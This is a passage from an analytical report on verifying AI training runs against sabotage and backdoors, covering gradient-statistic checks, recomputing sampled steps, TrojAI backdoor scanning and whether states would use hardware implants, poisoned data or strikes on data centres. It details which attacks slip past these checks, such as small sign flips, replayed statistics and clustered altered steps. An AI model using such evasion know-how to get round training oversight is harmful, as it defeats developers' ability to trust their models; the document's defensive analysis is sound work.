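Banerjee and Aarne consider model sabotage relatively easy to detect by monitoring performance and running benchmark tests. This is probably right for severe damage, but faulty hardware has altered models while leaving the loss almost normal. Statistics about the gradients can reveal more. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, a system for verifying another scientist's training run, use one that compares the mean μ of a gradient's entries with the mean q of their squares:

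signal = μ² / q

If an attacker reverses the sign of each entry with probability s, q doesn't change but μ shrinks to about (1 − 2s)μ, so the signal falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its normal value. Reversing 30% of the signs reduces the signal to 16%, and this check caught every such run. Reversing 10% reduces it to 64%, and the check caught none of these runs for two of the three model types and 29% of them for the third.

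Nguyen and colleagues also fabricated parts of some runs by repeating genuine statistics with a little added noise. The three detectors they tried were barely better than chance at distinguishing these runs from genuine ones. An implant in the device that reports the statistics could use the same trick, much as Stuxnet replayed normal sensor readings. In the simplest training arrangement, every accelerator receives the same average gradient, so the operator can compute the statistics on several machines and compare them.

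### Redundant arithmetic

The simplest way to check a calculation is to repeat it on another chip, which doubles the cost. There is a much cheaper test for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in training. It comes from Rūsiņš Freivalds, whose work in the 1970s Liu and Sharma cite as a forerunner of their own random checks. Suppose that an accelerator reports C as the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The checker chooses a random column r of zeros and ones and tests whether

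A(Br) = Cr

If the matrix product C is wrong, each test has at least a 50% chance of detecting the error, so ten tests miss it at most about once in 1,000 times. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, and each test takes about 6n². For n = 8,192, ten tests add less than 0.4% to the arithmetic, though moving the matrices to another chip also takes time.

These odds assume exact arithmetic. Accelerators round their results, so the checker has to accept small differences, and an implant could hide an error within them. If run on a different chip, the test catches incorrect multiplication, but it doesn't catch altered data or weights because it only checks whether the original chip multiplied its inputs correctly.

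### Recomputing a sample of steps

Recomputation checks a whole training step. The checker loads the recorded weights, optimiser state and batch, repeats the step on other hardware and compares the result with the recorded one. If the operator recomputes a randomly chosen fraction p of the steps and an attacker altered k steps, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of the steps are chosen at random and recomputed, the chance of catching at least one altered step is about 63% when 100 steps were altered and 99% when 460 were. Recomputing 1% of the steps would therefore probably expose a single altered board if it interfered often enough, whereas inspecting 1% of the boards would probably miss it.

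The table applies the formula to attacks from earlier sections. Most of the step counts come from experiments on small models, so the results are only illustrative for a large one.

| Attack | Steps altered | Chance of catching it at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One edit to the weights during an update | 1 | 1% |
| A backdoor created with five specially chosen batches | 5 | 5% |
| AiSpy's marked image, inserted into 200 batches | 200 | 87% |
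| 250 poisoned documents, substituted in different steps | 250 | 92% |
| A small error in every gradient for 10,000 steps | 10,000 | over 99.99% |

Recomputing part of a training run is much better at catching steady sabotage than a brief, precise change. To have a 95% chance of catching an attack that alters only five batches, the operator would have to recompute about 45% of the run.

The checking machines need only about p times the cluster's computing power, because they can work through a large batch in pieces. Storage is a bigger problem. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang calculate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes.

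An operator can save storage by recomputing whole stretches between checkpoints, but this helps an attacker who alters steps close together. If all 100 altered steps fall within one stretch and the operator recomputes 1% of the stretches, the chance of catching them falls from 63% to 1%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in SciCheck, which had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of checking any particular stretch.

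### What the formula assumes

The auditor must be able to reproduce the trainer's arithmetic exactly. Because computers round, the sum of three numbers can depend on the order in which a chip adds them, and different GPU models use different orders. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a solution. The trainer computes at higher precision than the model needs and rounds after each layer. If a number is so close to a rounding boundary that another GPU might round it the other way, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

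With this method, three different Nvidia GPU models produced identical weights. The auditor repeats the whole run and compares a final hash with the trainer's. If the hashes differ, the auditor and trainer compare their checkpoints from halfway through the run, then keep halving the interval until they find where the runs diverged. With a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 comparisons.

If a training run can't be reproduced exactly, the checker must allow a margin of error. For one type of image model, Nguyen and colleagues had to set this margin as high as 84% of the distance the weights moved during the stretch of training being checked. In one test, a stretch passed even though the fabricated run had skipped 15 of its 50 steps.

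The record of inputs must also be accurate. If an implant changes a batch before the software records it, the checker will repeat the step with the altered batch and get the same result. Comparing the recorded batches with the signed data set reveals the change. The checker must also confirm that each stretch starts with the final weights of the previous one, and that the last stretch ends with the finished model. Otherwise, someone could present an accurate record of training a different model.

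The attacker must not know in advance which steps the operator will recompute. Liu and Sharma's software chooses using a hash that includes the step's result, so the choice isn't made until the step is over. Nguyen and colleagues warn against choosing a fixed number of stretches of the run and revealing them as training proceeds, because an attacker could safely alter the rest of the run after the last one was revealed.

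The hardware used to check a training run must not contain the same implant as the hardware that ran it, because the implant could repeat the same error during the check. Liu and Sharma recompute steps on the trainer's own machines and assume that an attacker can't forge the checking software. That assumption may be reasonable when the concern is a researcher who exaggerates results, but not when it is an implant in firmware that runs below the software.

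Researchers working on verification of international agreements take this problem more seriously, because the parties don't trust each other's machines. Scher and Thiergart discuss repeating part of a declared workload in a separate data centre that all parties trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes collecting evidence with taps on the network cables and checking random samples of it in air-gapped environments.

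An AI company could apply the same idea within its own site by buying a small group of accelerators from another supplier to check the training run. Srivastava and colleagues' results suggest that the checking chips can be a different model from the training chips. However, all three GPUs they used came from Nvidia, and a backdoor shared across Nvidia's products could affect them all.

A mismatch could come from sabotage or from silent data corruption, so the operator would have to check whether the errors came from one faulty chip or formed a pattern across many.

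### Costs of the existing systems

| | Largest model | What the checker repeats | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million parameters | The whole run | 1.2 to 1.4 times the normal training time for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 parameters | Ten stretches of 50 steps | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining the model |
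| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | About 1% of steps | Up to 1.19 times the normal time and 1.11 times the memory |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 405 billion parameters (estimate only) | Selected calculations | About 2% to 10% of the training cost, plus the cost of the proofs |

Most of SciCheck's overhead comes from a full reference run that the verifier uses to build the statistical checks. Recomputing the ten stretches took less than 1.5 seconds and, in the experiments, caught nearly everything the full system caught.

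Liu and Sharma's system is the closest to practical use. With 1% of steps recomputed, it almost always detected data substitutions large enough to poison a model. Its mathematical guarantee is weaker against weight changes designed to leave both the fingerprint and the optimiser state untouched. A falsified gradient would normally change the optimiser state, so the 1% chance per step of being checked should apply to it.

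None of these teams tested a cluster of thousands of accelerators. Liu and Sharma used two GPUs for their largest model, and Srivastava and colleagues left distributed training to future work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have only a design and expect a usable prototype to take about 36 months. Their design relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let an outsider confirm a calculation without seeing the private data. A company that checks its own cluster doesn't need that secrecy and can recompute the steps directly.

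In one set of measurements, making training exactly reproducible added 1.6% to 8.2% overhead for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs. The overhead could be much higher when several GPUs in a server share the work of each layer, because the existing settings for reproducibility slow the connections between GPUs by 64% to 89%.

Their design also needs an independent record of network traffic. They prefer to collect it with physical taps that belong to the auditor. The alternative is DPUs with attested firmware, which they concede are weaker against attackers who tamper with firmware or the supply chain. Neither option records traffic between GPUs inside a server.

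### Poisoned data in an honest record

Recomputation can't detect poisoned data that the operator approved and the software recorded faithfully. The checker loads the same poisoned document, computes the same gradient and gets the same weights. SciCheck caught every run with falsified labels because the verifier had the correct labels. If the approved data set had contained the false labels, the recomputation would have matched the original run.

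The operator therefore has to inspect the data separately, and random sampling is a poor way to do this. If a data set of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, someone who reads a million at random has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one, and might not recognise it.

Liu and Sharma's record includes hashes of short, overlapping passages of text, so an operator who later learns of a suspicious phrase can check whether the model trained on a passage that contained it. Signed data also helps narrow down the cause of poisoning, because a poisoned document with a valid signature must have entered the dataset before it was signed, not through a drive or network card in the cluster.

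### Scanning the finished model

The operator can also search the finished model for backdoors, whatever their origin. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a programme on this problem, called TrojAI, in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has other models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, but it needs far more computing power than weight analysis.

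They describe detection in large language models as an unsolved problem, with traditional methods computationally infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers. Trigger inversion doesn't have to try them all, but a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, with no fixed phrase to find. TrojAI could start work on these models only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, so it had less time to study them than image models.

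Scans also raise false alarms. Models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues found that attackers might be able to exploit these "natural Trojans" in the same way as planted ones. An inspector who finds a trigger may therefore not know whether someone planted it.

A clean scan is weak evidence because the scanner could easily have missed a backdoor. Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of containing one, and that a scanner detects half of all backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. After a clean scan, the chance of a backdoor is

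(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 2.8%

If the scanner detected only a tenth of backdoors, the chance of a backdoor would still be 5% after the scan. A scan that runs the model on unaltered chips would probably miss a backdoor like HAMLOCK's, because part of it is in the hardware.

An operator who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably without harming the model's normal performance, and that some of the vulnerability may remain. Returning to a checkpoint from before the backdoor appeared would be safer. If the backdoor came from tampering during training, the operator could look for where it began by recomputing the run from successive signed checkpoints until the results diverged. If it came from approved data, the results would never diverge, and the operator would have to find the poisoned documents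 and retrain without them.

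## Whether a state would use implants for sabotage rather than theft

An air gap makes theft harder than sabotage, but a government might do neither. Its choice would depend on what it would gain from stealing, delaying or subverting a model, and on whether another method would achieve the same result with fewer resources.

### What each kind of attack is worth

A state that steals a model can use it whatever its rival does next. An air gap removes most of this gain, because the weights are too large for the covert channels that researchers have demonstrated. However, Harris and Harris (2025) write in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report for the company Gladstone AI, that some states could plausibly extract weights from a computer's leaked signals under certain conditions. They redacted the supporting details, and the one demonstration they describe recovered only the architecture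 of a small model from the hardware's power use. An architecture can be described on a page, so this is little evidence that anyone can extract terabytes of weights.

Delaying a rival is worth most in a close race. A state that is two months behind takes the lead if it delays its rival by three months, but a state that is a year behind would still be nine months behind. A delay to one company also matters less if the same country has another close behind. If the leading company is two months ahead of the second, a six-month delay to the leader sets the country back by only about two months. Isolating a cluster makes a delay harder to cause and to confirm, but no less valuable.

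The value of subversion grows with the number of people who use the model. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a fictional Chinese operation in 2028 against an American coding agent. The agent adds subtle security flaws when it recognises American code. Banks and defence contractors install that code, and nine months pass before the developer discovers the problem. Isolating the training cluster would not reduce the value of subversion, because the developer still distributes the finished model. However, the attackers in the story poison public code and don't use hardware.

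A state could also combine theft with sabotage. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that one such plan was a very real possibility. China would wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. It would then steal what it needed, sabotage the company's further work in a way it could deny, and let Chinese companies finish developing superintelligence.

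An air gap would make a model harder to steal, but it might also remove a reason not to sabotage the training run. A state that expects to steal the model wants the run to succeed, but without any hope of getting a copy it would lose nothing by damaging the run. This is an inference from incentives, and there is no public evidence that any government has reasoned this way.

### Other routes to the same damage

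Few public figures exist for the cost of these operations, so most of the entries in this table are rough judgements.

| | Cost | Lead time | Reliability | Deniability | After one use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware implant | High | Often years | Fair for a shutdown, poor for a precise change | Good | Inspectors can look for the same design elsewhere |
| Poisoned public data | Very low | Months or years | Poor | Very good | Developers can filter out that text, but new text is cheap |
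| Recruited insider | Moderate | Months or years | Good, if the insider has access | Fair | The state may lose the recruit |
| Attack on the grid | Moderate to high | Months or years | Fair, because of backup power | Fair | The utility can close the way in |
| Drone or missile strike | Low to high | Days or weeks in wartime | Good | Poor | The state needs another weapon |

Implants take the most preparation. The state needs access to a supplier or a shipment, as the NSA had, and a payload that suits the target. But the implant is then already inside the secured facility, and the failures it causes can look like ordinary faults. If an inspector finds one, the state could lose every implant of that design, including any it uses to spy on other targets. Similarly, Banerjee and Aarne argue that states have a limited supply of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the vendor, and may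 not want to use them up on less important targets.

Poisoned public data suits subversion better than delay, because the attacker can't choose when it takes effect.

Unlike an isolated implant, an insider can watch the training run, choose when to act and report whether the sabotage worked. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely, with the threat of prosecution as some deterrent. An insider who gets caught may also name the recruiter, whereas an implant may contain nothing that identifies its maker.

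Some states may already be preparing attacks on the grid. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, cites warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored hackers are gaining access to critical infrastructure networks so they can disrupt them in a crisis. A long power cut would stop a training run but also affect nearby homes and hospitals. A state that only wanted to slow an AI project might consider that too likely to provoke retaliation.

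China could also delay new clusters by delivering equipment late. Harris and Harris expect China to divert generators, transformers and other components to its own data centres without announcing a policy, so that American buyers blame high demand. Late deliveries wouldn't stop a cluster that was already running, but inspectors would have no tampering to find.

### Drone strikes on data centres

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby drone strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for a joint US-Israeli military campaign. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE,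 Bahrain*, reports that the outages affected banking and payments.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In April, disruption to a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. In September AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that after the first strike AWS advised customers in Bahrain to move, and that most did so before April.

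Ordinary cloud customers can copy their data to another country over a network. Moving a large model out of an air-gapped training cluster would be harder, because under the SL5 draft it could leave its enclave only on encrypted drives. An operator who kept every checkpoint at one site could lose the model if the building were destroyed.

Iran did not try to hide its role. State media said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because of its support for the US military, according to torre.news' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). The strikes are strong evidence that a state at war will attack data centres, but weak evidence that a state would attack one to slow AI development, because neither the stated motive nor the reported damage involved a training run.

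Ukraine's strikes on Russia in October 2026 came closer to an attack on AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes drone attacks on three data centres owned by the internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. The sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, whose Nvidia A100 chips Russia can't easily replace. According to the article, the loss is likely to set back Russian AI but hardly affect the global race, because Russia may be three to five years behind the leaders. The sites also supported email, payments and navigation, so AI may not have been the main target.

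A small physical attack could sabotage a data centre for far less than an implant operation that cost millions. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that destroying a key component of a large data centre could cost less than $20,000. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris value the site at $2 billion and put the attacker's budget at $20,000 to $30,000. If the site had a useful life of five years, six months of use would be worth about $200 million, more than 6,000 times the cost of the attack.

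Nobody tested this attack, and Harris and Harris withhold the method. They say that simple, cheap additions to the site could block the cheapest versions of the attack. They also want security good enough to identify attackers, so that the United States could credibly threaten retaliation. If a small team could currently avoid being identified, deniability would be less of an advantage for implants.

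Better protection against drones could make implants more attractive again. According to The Times of Israel, the UAE is considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant facilities for a major AI project. Any implants in the servers would still be carried into such facilities.

### The case that states will sabotage each other's projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. Because each side knows this, each has a reason to hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

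*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives two motives for sabotage: fear that a rival will gain a strategic advantage, and fear that it will build an AI system that nobody can control. Sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to model poisoning and, in extreme cases, to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might deter states from pursuing provocative projects.

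Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their argument on an analogy with nuclear deterrence and on the claim that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. If that claim is wrong for well-protected clusters, the threat of sabotage is weaker there. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes this condition explicitly, saying that states could rely on sabotage if it is "sufficiently easy".

An implant is also a poor deterrent. A state has to make its threat known, but if it reveals enough about the implant to be believed, the operator can look for it. The threat also has to be conditional, so that the damage doesn't happen if the rival backs down. An implant in an isolated cluster might cause the damage anyway, because the state may have no way to call it off. Strikes and cyberattacks from outside suit deterrence better. An implant would be more useful to a state that had given up on deterrence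 and wanted the project to fail.

Harris and Harris offer more direct evidence that data centres are vulnerable. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former state hackers and AI researchers. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with former special forces operators to assess its security. They describe BMCs as an ideal target for an attack like Stuxnet, and say one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's BMC chips. An attacker who compromised ASPEED could reach a large share of AI servers.

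Harris and Harris interviewed people who had carried out similar operations, which is a good way to find weaknesses that a data centre's owners have overlooked. But most of the interviewees are anonymous, and the redactions prevent outsiders from checking some of the most serious claims. Harris and Harris are also arguing for a major government effort to secure AI infrastructure. They show that knowledgeable people consider sabotage easy, but not that a state intends it. Their most striking figures concern a cheap physical attack, so they are stronger evidence for sabotage in general than for the use of implants.

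### Reasons for doubt

Banerjee and Aarne consider model sabotage by states unlikely at current capability levels. They argue that the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI, and that AI is not yet essential to weapons development. States have historically limited sabotage to military technology, as with Stuxnet, or critical infrastructure. As an example of infrastructure sabotage, Banerjee and Aarne cite Triton, malware that targeted industrial control systems. A state caught sabotaging a model would also face diplomatic damage and possible retaliation.

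They expect this to change if AI becomes central to weapons, and both of their reasons could weaken quickly. They treat attacks on training infrastructure separately from attacks on the model. They call bugs or inefficiencies that slow AI development "quite plausible", especially in an intense arms race, but leave them out of their analysis. A hardware implant that slowed a cluster would fall into this category.

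Even a state with a motive for sabotage might not choose an implant. Harris and Harris believe that the Chinese government has almost certainly penetrated every leading US AI company. If they are right, China may already have people who could disrupt a training run, which would make an implant less useful. Their claim is hard to check, but the same reasoning applies to any state with a good source inside a company.

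A state can't wait for an arms race before it starts work on implants, because by then the rival may have installed its hardware. It might therefore plant them early, without having decided whether to use them. Suppose that planting them costs $50 million, that there is a 10% chance the state will ever want to use them, and that they would then have a 30% chance of working. The operation pays for itself only if the damage is worth at least

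$50 million ÷ (0.1 × 0.3) ≈ $1.7 billion

A government might consider sabotage worthwhile if it believed a few months' delay could decide a race to superintelligence, but probably not if it saw AI as an ordinary industry. So even if Banerjee and Aarne are right that sabotage is unlikely now, a state could already be planting implants to use later.

Sabotage by implant seems to make most sense in peacetime, against an isolated and well-guarded cluster where the state has no insider, and when it needs the damage to look accidental. Drones are faster and more dependable in an open war, and poisoned data is far cheaper for subversion.

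### The lack of known cases

No case of a state using an implant to sabotage an AI training run appears to be publicly known. This is only slight evidence that none has happened, because a successful attack would look like faulty hardware, and a company that discovered one might keep it quiet. The fast16 malware, for example, stayed out of public view for about 20 years.

Suppose that someone starts with a 20% belief that such sabotage has occurred, and thinks that any case would have had a 10% chance of becoming public by now. After hearing of no cases, they should lower that belief to

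(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

The lack of cases doesn't support the opposite conclusion either, since we would expect to hear of none whether implants were very stealthy or didn't exist.

Past experience also comes mostly from situations where theft over a network was still possible. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most leading AI companies were far below SL5, so a state could still try to steal their models this way. States would have a strong incentive to switch from theft to sabotage only after companies isolated their clusters. Operators could provide more useful evidence by taking apart a random sample of their servers and publishing the results, even if they found nothing.
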